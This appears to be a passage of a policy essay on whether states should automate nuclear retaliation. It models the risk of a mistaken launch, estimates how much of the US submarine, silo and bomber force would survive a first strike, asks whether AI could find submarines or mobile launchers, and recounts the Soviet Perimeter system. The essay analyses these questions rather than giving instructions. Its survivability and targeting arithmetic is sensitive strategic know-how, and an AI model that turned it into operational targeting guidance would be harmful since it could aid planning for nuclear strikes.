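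The model compares the machine with a state that would ride out an attack, so it overstates the added risk of automation for states that plan to launch on warning. Their officers and leaders might already launch by mistake, and only the additional risk counts against the machine. Former Soviet officers gave a similar reason for Perimeter, saying that leaders who knew retaliation was assured would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning.

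The assumption that all disasters are equally bad matters less than it might seem. If a mistaken launch is twice as bad as a deliberate attack, the limit falls from 0.04 to 0.02 per cent, and if it is half as bad, the limit rises to 0.08 per cent. A mistaken launch could be worse because it kills people in a country that wasn't going to attack and provokes a reply from forces at full strength. But it might also destroy some of those forces before they could reply, which would make it less bad.

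The limit on *f* depends much more on the assumption that deterrence rises linearly with *s*. Even a modest chance of losing its cities might deter an enemy, which can be represented by setting the yearly chance of attack to *a*(1 − *s*)². At an *s* of 0.95, a machine could then add almost nothing to deterrence, and the limit on *f* drops to 0.0024 per cent.

Wohlstetter warned against counting on such a cautious enemy. He thought deterrence depended on comparing risks, and that Soviet leaders who feared defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack might see a surprise attack as the safer course. With an enemy that desperate, the last few percentage points of certainty could matter most. If the chance of attack is *a*(1 − *s*¹⁰), the limit at the same *s* is about 0.31 per cent, more than a hundred times higher than for the cautious enemy, but nobody has the data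 to choose between these curves.

*s* may also depend on a threshold. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a planner who first works out how many missiles must survive for the retaliation to be punishing enough. On this view, *s* is the chance that more than that number survive. A state that expects to keep far more than it needs could lose several launchers to a rival's new tracking software with little change in *s*, but the same loss could make *s* fall sharply for a state near the threshold.

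Engineers also cannot choose *r* and *f* separately. *The Strategy of Conflict* describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. More money can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, stricter rules against one usually allow more of the other. A machine set to require more evidence before firing would make fewer mistaken launches but miss more real attacks. If that lowered *r* from 0.99 to 0.96, then with *s* at 0.95, the machine would have to keep *f* below 0.01 per cent instead of 0.04 per cent.

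Designers might try to get round this by requiring two systems to agree. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should use pairs of algorithms trained on different data, much as it already requires two types of sensor to confirm an attack. Suppose each program has a 1 per cent chance a year of falsely reporting an attack. If the errors are independent, the chance that both err in the same year is 0.01 per cent, and the chance that they err in the same few minutes is far lower. But if one error in ten has a cause that affects both programs at once, the chance that they err together is at least 0.1 per cent, which is over the limit. Shared causes are easy to imagine, because both programs would have to learn what an attack looks like from simulations, which the same people might write.

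The model treats a rival's errors as independent of one's own, but two automated systems would react to each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether reciprocal fear could multiply a small chance of attack even between two rational players. Something similar could happen between machines. Suppose every false alert in one country, including any set off by the rival, has an even chance of setting off a false alert in the other. Each country then has twice as many false alerts as it would have alone, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A machine with an *f* of 0.03 per cent when tested by itself would have an *f* of about 0.06 per cent in service, and would no longer be worth having.

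Horowitz and colleagues argue in a footnote that automation that speeds up a response may help when one side has it, by strengthening deterrence and giving leaders more time, but may do harm when both sides have it. This reverses the usual argument for matching a rival's automation. If Russia's system is fast and reacts to American alerts, a slow American system ends the chain of reactions that a fast one would continue.

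### What the false alarms can tell us about *f*

The three best-known false alarms bear on whether any machine could stay below 0.04 per cent. In November 1979 fighters took off before officers realised that the American warning system was showing a test scenario. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five missiles, but they had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Depp and Scharre report that Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the alarm because five was a suspiciously small number and ground radars had picked up nothing.

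Three alarms in two countries over the five years from 1979 to 1983 come to 0.3 per country per year. Spread over roughly 60 years of missile warning in both countries, the rate is 0.025, a twelfth as high. Neither figure is reliable. Governments, especially the Soviet Union's, kept such events secret, so the true count is probably higher. Engineers have since replaced much of the equipment and removed the known causes, which should make those particular failures rarer. But the three causes had almost nothing in common, so we can infer little from these fixes about the next failure.

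*f* is the chance of a mistaken launch, and none of these alarms led to one. To keep *f* under 0.04 per cent, a machine would have to launch on fewer than one such alarm in 750 at the higher rate, or about one in 60 at the lower.

In two of these three cases, those of 1979 and 1983, a machine that required radar to confirm satellite warnings would probably not have fired. In 1980, a machine that read the sensors directly would have detected no missiles, but one that took its data from the faulty equipment would have received false reports of them. We can choose a simple rule that handles all three cases only because we know what went wrong in each. In a real war, an enemy might destroy the radars first, and a machine that required radar confirmation would then never fire.

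The absence of any mistaken launch is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Two countries have each gone 60 years without one, for a total of 120 years. The usual upper bound on the yearly chance, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the number of years, so this record is compatible with a chance as high as 2.5 per cent. Showing through experience alone that *f* is below 0.04 per cent would take about 7,500 such years. People also made the final judgement in these systems, so the record is little guide to how a machine would perform in their place.

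Engineers could instead run a machine through millions of simulated years. In the podcast interview, Horowitz defends simulation up to a point, because human operators train on the same simulated attacks and a missile launch is fairly well defined, so an algorithm can learn to recognise it. His argument is fair for detecting launches but much less reassuring for deciding to retaliate, because the dangerous cases are the ones nobody thought to simulate.

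Leaders will therefore act on what they believe *f* to be. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology more than its performance warrants at first, less than it warrants after some disappointments, and the right amount only with experience. A government that automates while trust is too high will underestimate *f*. A state with a secure second strike gives up little by waiting until that period is over.

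The waiting state's own *f* may not be zero either. Horowitz thinks some AI will enter nuclear warning anyway because conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, and he names this as one way his argument could be wrong. Many small additions, each good but imperfect, might interact and raise the risk in ways that are hard to describe, let alone measure.

### Objections to waiting

Lowther and McGiffin's objection, that waiting means accepting many deaths, is strongest if the enemy has held weapons in reserve that a fast response could destroy. Wohlstetter wrote that in an accidental or badly planned war, attacks on the enemy's remaining bombers, combined with air defences and shelters, might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million.

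The model can include this benefit. Let *b* be the share of the harm that a fast response would prevent if an attack came. The limit on *f* then rises by *a*(1 − *r*)*b*. With *a* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.99, this adds only 0.01 percentage points even if the response prevented all the harm. The gain is small because a state with such reliable retaliation would rarely face a deliberate attack. It would be larger if deterrence worked less well than the model assumes, or if a rival's mistaken launch came in several waves. But forces that can quickly destroy an enemy's weapons on the ground are also useful for striking first. Wohlstetter warned that they could provoke the attack they were supposed to blunt, so they might raise *a* in peacetime even if they would save lives in a war.

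Another objection is that an enemy may doubt that a slow state would retaliate. Retaliation can't bring back destroyed cities, and a surviving president might decide not to kill millions more people. An enemy that expected this would see less risk in attacking. *s* should account for this doubt. If the forces have a 0.99 chance of surviving and the president a 0.9 chance of using them, *s* is about 0.89 and the limit on *f* rises to 0.1 per cent, which strengthens the case for a machine.

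But an enemy could also doubt that a leader who plans to launch quickly would really do it. Wohlstetter thought that because missiles can't be recalled, a government would need much clearer evidence before firing one than before sending off its bombers, and would be less likely to fire at all. The evidence is clearest after nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's own soil. An enemy that counted on mercy at that point would be risking its own cities on a guess about one person's state of mind. Presidents were no more certain to retaliate before any country automated, so a rival's new system gives the United States no new reason to worry about whether its president would.

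The most serious objection is that leaders may not trust their own forces to survive. The argument for patience depends on their estimate of *s*, which they can't test without a war. If a president thinks *s* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5, the average is 0.725 and the limit on *f* is about 0.27 per cent, nearly seven times the limit for a president who is sure *s* is 0.95. Horowitz and colleagues accept that leaders who think a rival's technology threatens their deterrent may put forces on higher alert or delegate launch authority, whether or not the threat is real.

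But that president should be at least as unsure about *r* and *f*. Submarines have patrolled for more than sixty years, and navies can practise hunting their own, but no country has comparable experience with automated launch decisions.

Russia and China may have less confidence that their forces would survive a first strike than the United States has in its own. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz considers the possibility that only the United States has a reliable second strike. Russia and China have worried for decades that an American attack could kill their leaders before they could respond. If they automate for that reason, they are reacting to American strength, and the United States would gain nothing by copying them. American weapons that threaten Russian and Chinese forces could even be adding to the danger to the United States, because they give those governments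 a reason to accept riskier machines, which raises *q*, the risk that American automation can't reduce.

For the United States, the sensible response to doubts about *s* is to find and repair the weakest part of the system. Some repairs would themselves use automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest uncrewed aircraft that could relay messages if satellites failed, and networks that restore themselves after jamming or an attack. Either could help a president's order get through without giving a machine any part in the decision to launch. Wohlstetter's old list suggests that such links deserve attention first, because he expected missile submarines to survive an attack well but have severe problems receiving the order to retaliate.

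## How much of the US force and its command would survive a surprise attack

More than half of the nuclear warheads that the United States deploys are on submarines. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that the country deploys about 1,770 warheads: roughly 970 on submarine missiles, 400 on missiles in silos, 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe. Their earlier estimate of the whole stockpile, 3,708 warheads, was close to the 3,748 that the government later disclosed it had in September 2023.

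### Submarines, silos and bombers

The US Navy has 14 missile submarines, eight based in Washington State and six in Georgia. Repairs keep some in port, so eight to ten are usually at sea. Four or five of these are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and the Navy could bring another four or five to full alert within hours or days. A typical boat carries 20 missiles and about 90 warheads. The Congressional Research Service similarly reports around 1,000 warheads on 12 operational boats.

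A surprise attack would almost certainly destroy the US missile submarines in port. Those at sea are safe as long as the enemy can't find them, and firing early would not make them harder to find. Their missiles can fly more than 12,000 kilometres and an average patrol lasts 77 days, so a president could wait for days before using them.

The Air Force has 400 silo missiles, each with one warhead, at locations any enemy knows. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, a silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2), and about 16 missiles would be left. If 80 per cent of missiles work, a president who waits can deliver about 13 warheads from silos, while one who launches before the attack lands can deliver 320. The pressure to decide within minutes comes mostly from the possible loss of those roughly 300 warheads.

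About 60 US bombers have nuclear missions, and they don't normally have weapons on board. A surprise attack on their few bases would destroy most of them. If rising tension gave a day or two of warning, crews could load the weapons and scatter the aircraft among smaller airfields, some of them in Canada. Taking off quickly would not commit the United States to a nuclear war, because bombers can turn back.

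American policy has long treated the silo missiles as expendable. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* quotes a 1981 presidential directive "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" on warning alone, and a White House official who said in 1997 that the United States would confirm detonations before retaliating. Pimpale, who wrote the paper, thinks it highly likely that this is still the policy. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Blair's account of a military that never accepted riding out an attack. Both could be true if presidents have declined to depend on an early launch while their planners made it the easiest option to choose.

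The Air Force plans to spend about $141 billion replacing its silo missiles with a new one, Sentinel. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a more capable missile wouldn't solve the problems of launching on warning. Sentinel would sit in silos like the old missiles, so future presidents would face the same deadline for deciding whether to launch.

### The survival calculation

A rough estimate of the retaliation from submarines multiplies five numbers:

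boats at sea × warheads per boat × share of boats surviving × reliability × chance that the order gets through

Eight submarines with 20 missiles each and four warheads on each missile would carry 640 warheads. If an enemy destroyed half the submarines, 80 per cent of the missiles worked and the launch order had a 90 per cent chance of arriving, the expected number of warheads delivered would be about 230. With the current average of 90 warheads per submarine, the total at sea would be 720 and the expected number delivered would be about 260.

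Only the numbers of boats and warheads come from published counts. The other three inputs are assumptions. Losing half the boats at sea is a pessimistic one, because no country is known to be able to inflict that loss. The table keeps 90 warheads a boat and 80 per cent reliability, and varies the other inputs.

| Case | Boats at sea | Boats surviving | Warheads delivered if the order arrives | Chance that the order arrives | Expected warheads |
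|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the boats lost | 8 | 4 | 288 | 90% | 259 |
| Only boats on hard alert count, half lost | 4 | 2 | 144 | 90% | 130 |
| All but one lost | 8 | 1 | 72 | 90% | 65 |
| None lost | 8 | 8 | 576 | 90% | 518 |
| None lost, weak command | 8 | 8 | 576 | 50% | 288 |

Even one surviving submarine could deliver about 72 warheads, enough to destroy dozens of cities. Most of those warheads are several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

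The expected numbers can be misleading. The average is higher in the last row than in the first, but the United States is in a much worse position because there is an even chance that nothing arrives. Missile failures mostly average out. If 80 missiles survive and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the number that work will nearly always be between 50 and 75. But if the order fails, none of the boats will fire.

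Suppose the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of the eight boats, independently of the others. The chance of losing all eight is then 1 in 256, or 0.4 per cent, compared with a 10 per cent chance of losing the order. Losing the whole fleet would be as likely as losing the order only if each boat had a 75 per cent chance of being destroyed. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a new sensor that could find one American submarine could probably find the others.

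If one surviving boat is enough to deter, these inputs give a chance of about 0.9 that retaliation succeeds if the state waits (*s*). Making every boat invulnerable would raise *s* by less than half a percentage point. Raising the chance that the order gets through from 90 to 99 per cent would raise *s* to almost 0.99.

Extra warheads would help even less. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026, and *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimates that each country could deploy hundreds more within weeks. Loading every submarine missile with its maximum of eight warheads would let four surviving boats retaliate with 512 warheads instead of 288, but there would still be a 10 per cent chance of no retaliation.

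The number of boats matters more, and it will soon fall as the Navy replaces its 14 submarines with 12 quieter ones that carry 16 missiles each. The first new boat is 17 months late. Unless the Navy extends the service life of more than one old boat, it will have fewer than 12 operational boats for about three years. With a fleet of 12, about seven boats would be at sea if the share at sea stayed the same as today.

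By the same calculation, with four submarines surviving and receiving the order, the US would deliver about 300 warheads in all if it waited and about 600 if it launched its silo missiles on warning. It is hard to imagine an enemy that 300 warheads wouldn't deter. The silo missiles matter much more if the submarines fail, which is the best argument for keeping them.

### How the order is meant to get through

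For a submarine to retaliate, someone with the authority to order it must survive and decide to do so, a transmitter must work, and the submarine must receive the message. If each of these four steps has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them do is only 89 per cent.

Under American law, the vice-president is first in line if the president dies, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, beginning with the secretary of state. One of these successors stays away when the rest gather for events such as the State of the Union address. After an attack on Washington, officers would have to find out who was the most senior survivor, reach that person and confirm their identity. Pimpale thinks that switching to a backup leader probably takes more than 30 minutes in most countries. With a delay that long, the silo missiles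 would be hit before a successor could order their launch, but the submarines could still launch later.

The Air Force keeps converted Boeing 747s from which a president or successor could run a war. The Navy's E-6B aircraft relay orders to submarines and can also launch the silo missiles if an attack destroys the missiles' underground control centres. From 1961 to 1990, the United States had a command plane in the air at all times. Today's command planes mostly wait on the ground. They need a few minutes' warning to escape and can't stay up indefinitely, but they are hard to find once airborne. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the curvature of the Earth limits how far away a radar can track them.

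Seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequencies penetrate some tens of metres, so a submarine can listen by trailing a wire or a buoy near the surface. The land antennas that send these signals are few and very large, and an enemy would attack them early. A submarine on patrol also stays silent to hide its position, so commanders can't easily tell whether it received a message. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls the submarines the most survivable part of the American force but also the most brittle, because a submarine that can't communicate loses the use of all its missiles at once.

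Having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. If three routes each have a 70 per cent chance of working and fail independently, that likelihood is 97 per cent. But a single cause can disable several routes at once. Nuclear explosions at high altitude, for example, could damage satellites and electronics over a wide area. Hays warns that Russia may put nuclear weapons in low orbit and that China is deploying weapons that threaten the satellites that American nuclear command relies on. He adds that replacing analogue equipment with digital systems makes the network faster and more resilient but exposes it to hackers. He also says that too many organisations share responsibility for the work.

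Submarines can wait for orders, which makes up for some of this. If an attack cut every link and crews had a 50 per cent chance each day of restoring one, the chance that the order had got through after four days would be 94 per cent. The enemy would have to keep the links down for weeks to prevent retaliation, while under attack from any American forces that remained.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, considers hacking the likeliest way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. AI may help defenders as much as attackers. An intruder would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and the victim might discover him and take the intrusion for the start of an attack. He also couldn't test his software on the real target. Winter-Levy suggests that hacking might at least delay a response while the attacker looked for submarines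 and mobile missiles. Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances, but of the methods he considers, he calls a cyberattack the hardest to guarantee. The United States could lose its silo missiles during a delay of a few hours, but its submarines would be at risk only if the attacker could find them in that time.

A machine that launched by itself would not need a leader to survive and decide to retaliate. In the four-step example, it would raise the chance of retaliation from 89 to only 94 per cent, because the message would still have to be sent and received. This gain is probably the best argument for automating American retaliation, whether or not Russia has such a machine. Moving a successor out of Washington in a crisis would achieve part of the gain without risking a mistaken launch by software.

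### Could sensors and AI find the submarines?

All of this assumes that submarines will stay hard to find, which some experts doubt. A 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, described how radar satellites might detect the ripples a submarine causes on the surface, and how quantum magnetometers might detect its steel hull from much farther away than present instruments can. David Stupples, an electronic warfare specialist, forecasts that such methods, combined with AI, could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, judged this at least likely by the 2050s in most circumstances.

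Winter-Levy described how AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sonars, magnetic detectors and satellites, filtering out the noise and directing underwater drones to likely contacts. He doubted it would work well enough, because seawater is nearly opaque to radar, the drones have little endurance, and an enemy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

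Stefanick (2025) gives the most detailed technical reply, in *Undersea nuclear forces*. He notes that American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and because they keep moving, one may enter water that the searcher has just checked. If one full sweep of the area takes a time *T*, the chance of having found a moving submarine after a time *t* is about 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*). A 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about three times as long as one sweep, and a 99 per cent chance takes more than four times as long.

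Suppose, using invented figures, that the patrol area is 20 million square kilometres and that a hunting submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour can detect its target up to 10 kilometres away on either side. Each hunter then covers 400 square kilometres an hour. Fifty hunters, about as many attack submarines as the whole US Navy had in 2022, would need 42 days for one sweep and 125 days, longer than a normal patrol, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a given boat. If better software doubled the detection range, the 125 days would fall to 62. For the same chance of finding the boat within a day, the enemy would need more than 6,000 hunters at the original range.

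More sensitive detectors also raise more false alarms. A large search system may have to classify a million sounds an hour. If it mistakes one in 10,000 for a submarine, it produces 2,400 false contacts a day, compared with eight or ten real submarines. Stefanick explains that tracking software links these contacts into false tracks that look like real ones. Above a certain density of false alarms, the software loses its targets however much computing power it has.

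An attacker would also have to follow every missile submarine until the strike. Passive sonar gives a target's direction but not its distance, so a pursuer has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is, which is difficult unless the pursuer is both faster and quieter than the target. Drones typically lack the endurance to keep up the pursuit. A group of drones could compare bearings, but they would have to communicate, and their messages might reveal their position. Stefanick writes that nobody has demonstrated a sensor that could track submerged missile submarines from space.

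Recent research mostly supports him. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Warming seas may help the submarines, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that acoustic detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

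Some Chinese articles claim that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the claim were true and each submarine's fate were independent of the others', there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of eight would survive, and few leaders would start a nuclear war at that risk.

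From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy notes that this never came close to letting Washington disarm the Soviet Union. It still gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a navy's submarines can lose much of their concealment for years before the navy adapts.

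Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could create a new period of this kind. In his longer essay, the leading country, which could only be the United States or China, uses AI to make satellites, interceptors and guidance systems cheap enough to build in huge numbers. It strikes in peacetime, when only a few submarines are hidden, and shoots down whatever the other side launches in response. He estimates that this would take two to five years from the time the country gained a sufficient lead.

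His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when he expects AI to do most programming. AI already often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so this part of his timetable may be too slow. Hardware is a bigger obstacle than software. The plan calls for about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands on the ground, and he accepts that engineers would eventually have to wait for physical experiments. The plan also requires that the United States either not notice the build-up or not respond to it. The United States could respond without automating launch, for example by sending more submarines to sea, which would directly undermine a plan that depends on there being only a handful to find.

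Stefanick and Sanchez cover the detection methods people have proposed, and none of those will threaten the American fleet soon. They can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet, and AI might find one.

### Finding missiles on roads

The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, partly because the public would object to nuclear weapons on the highways. Russia and China have many. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making hardened silos and hidden launchers easier to destroy.

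AI suits the search for launchers better than the search at sea. Winter-Levy writes that the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, as well as many pictures of the launchers from parades. Software trained on these could greatly shrink the area an attacker must search or bombard.

The outcome then depends on the time between the last sighting and the explosion. A launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour. If a warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, covering that circle takes about 25 warheads. If the missile arrives ten minutes after the sighting, the circle's radius shrinks to about eight kilometres and three warheads might be enough. If the launcher drives twice as fast, the number rises to 11. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker,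 but the example shows why faster trucks are an effective defence.

Lalwani described other cheap countermeasures, drawing on work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald. A government can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or move its launchers at night and under cloud cover. In a war, it could attack the satellites. A government hiding its launchers doesn't need AI as good as the searcher's.

Pimpale notes that in peacetime Russia and China keep many of their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as silos. The launchers become hard to find only when they disperse in a crisis, and an enemy might take that for preparation to attack.

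### Countries with more to fear

Russian and Chinese submarines are in more danger than American ones. Their bases are close to American allies, who can watch the submarines leave, so both navies keep their missile submarines in "bastions", nearby seas that they defend with ships, aircraft and sensors. Russia uses the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China is believed to use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Stefanick thinks the defenders have the advantage there. If they find intruders three times as fast as an intruder finds missile submarines, the intruder has a 75 per cent chance of being found before it finds one.

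The newest Russian submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones. China's are noisier, although a retired US intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the US Navy couldn't count on finding them in a crisis. Both countries can therefore hope that some of their submarines would survive an attack, but with less confidence than the United States.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union planned to ride out an attack. Pimpale reports that its planners trusted their silos and mobile launchers to survive, and knew that their radars would confirm an attack too late to launch before it hit. Russia has since moved towards launch on warning. Its 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable information" that a massive air and space attack has crossed its border. Some scholars believe that China had no credible way to retaliate against the United States until about 2010. China has since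 built up its arsenal and early warning, and a Chinese military document describes launching before enemy warheads land.

North Korea and Pakistan are even more exposed. Neither has a fleet of missile submarines on regular patrol, and both are small enough for an enemy's missiles to reach their leaders within minutes. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike, but it is plainly a response to the fear that an enemy would try to destroy the country's leadership, and Pakistan has a similar fear of India.

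All four governments therefore have more reason than Washington to value speed.

### Do American weapons push rivals towards automation?

The United States itself causes some of the fear of a surprise attack. Lieber and Press calculated in 2006 that it could destroy Russia's nuclear forces on low alert by hitting 799 aim points with 2,890 warheads. They thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond, by which time most of Russia's weapons would be destroyed. The United States now deploys about 1,670 strategic warheads, far fewer than the plan required, but it has more in storage and its missiles are more accurate. A cautious Russian planner therefore couldn't dismiss the possibility of such a strike.

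Missile defence adds to the worry. Kristensen (2026) writes that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American defences will one day threaten their ability to retaliate. The present defences could not do so on their own. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If their failures were independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. Using four per warhead, the system could engage 11 warheads, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. Decoys would lower these chances.

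China's full arsenal would overwhelm American missile defences. But if an American first strike destroyed all but 11 of its weapons, the defences might well stop the rest. Beijing and Moscow worry about this combination of a first strike and missile defence, and one way to avoid it is to launch everything before the strike lands. American missile defence therefore gives them a reason to want faster and perhaps more automated warning.

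American defences also give rivals reasons to do things other than automate. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that goes under the defences. China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Both are expensive ways to make sure that some warheads get through, and neither lets a machine decide to launch. It is plausible that American defences encourage rivals to automate, but the weapons rivals have built are much better evidence that the defences lead them to enlarge and diversify their arsenals.

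Larger defences could strengthen the incentive. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A government watching such a system grow would have years to respond, and it might add warheads, prepare to launch faster, or both.

American submarines create a similar problem. Stefanick reports that the US Navy recently let it be known that it was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines in their bastions. In a war with China, American crews hunting ordinary attack submarines could also sink missile submarines in the same waters, and China might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it. Stefanick quotes the researcher David Logan, who suggests that the United States might limit such operations, even if that meant giving up some of its conventional advantage.

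## How states responded to automated and delegated launch systems in the past

The Soviet Union probably came closer than any other country to letting a machine order a nuclear launch, and the United States never built an equivalent. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a rival's automation doesn't compel a state to automate in return, because for most of the Cold War few people in Washington, if any, understood what the Soviet system did.

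The fact that two states had similar launch systems is not enough to show whether one felt compelled to match the other. We also need to consider which step a state gave to a machine or a junior officer, what that state feared, how much its rival knew, and what the rival did once it knew.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system, Perimeter, was meant to make retaliation possible after a decapitation strike. Soviet radars detected incoming missiles late, and Podvig writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that warning satellites added little time for a decision. Launch authority was also highly centralised, so an attack that killed a few people in Moscow might have left nobody able to fire hundreds of working missiles.

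Work on the system began in 1974, and it entered service in January 1985. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If leaders feared an attack, they could send a "preliminary command", which connected the links that carry launch orders but did not launch anything. It also authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation later, but only if sensors detected the light, radiation, shock waves or tremors of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the post had lost contact with the country's leaders and the General Staff.

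Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who worked on Perimeter, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 how the system checked for contact with the General Staff. If the line still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would shut itself down on the assumption that someone in charge was alive. If the line was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's account, says one man with a button would decide whether to launch, while others mention three officers.

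The officers would then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, these rockets would broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could launch without help from their crews after receiving the broadcast.

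The Soviet military tested the launch sequence on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system. The General Staff sent the activating message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched toward Kamchatka.

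### Could it have fired by itself?

Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automatic. If so, the men in the bunker had no real choice about whether to launch. Former Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon contradicted one another on this point (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995).

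Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed a version of the Soviet launch system in which the sensors would launch the command rockets directly. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a general named Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that another general, Danilevich, also said the military had found automatic triggers too dangerous and stopped developing them. But several others, including Korobushin himself, said the trigger was in place and that leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. Some of these men may have meant different things by a trigger, since the same sensors could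 have been wired to alert the officers instead of to fire the rockets.

Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s, which are better evidence than these recollections. They discuss an automatic mode that leaders would turn on in a "threatening period" while notifying the enemy that they had done so. They also show that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this mode. The 2001 chapter describes an early plan in which the rockets would launch when a timer ran out unless someone stopped it. Officials rejected the plan partly because they couldn't be sure that anyone would be able to stop the countdown.

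The Soviet Perimeter system most likely automated part of the assessment of an attack and nearly all of the transmission of launch orders, but left the decision to officers who had been given launch authority in advance. The Soviet Union had a much better reason than the United States to fear a strike that would kill its leaders, and its engineers had a design ready for automating the decision too, but its generals rejected it.

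### Perimeter today

Russia still maintains the command rockets. The commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. In 2022 Russia apparently flight-tested a new command rocket, Sirena-M. Satellite images from that August suggest a regiment at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, had begun receiving it. The regiment has three launchers and no nuclear weapons.

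Much less is known about the rest of the system. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place in 2009 but on "lower alert". In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, presumably because missiles based in Europe could arrive too quickly. There is no reliable public evidence about the system's current sensors or how much freedom its duty officers have. New rockets show that Moscow wants a launch order to get through after an attack, but they would be just as useful to a system where people make every decision.

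### When Washington found out

American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, which Blair says looked unremarkable at the time. Korobushin told Hines about the system in the early 1990s, and Blair described it in the New York Times on 8 October 1993. He wrote that American officials had corroborated key details.

Others were sceptical. Cornwell (1993), in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave*, reported that the Pentagon had no comment and that specialists thought the claim unlikely but possible. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993), attributes the same view to some American intelligence analysts. When Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, who had been director of the CIA when Blair's article came out, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." He may have been discreet, but his reply suggests that the US government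 had not spent years deciding whether to copy Perimeter.

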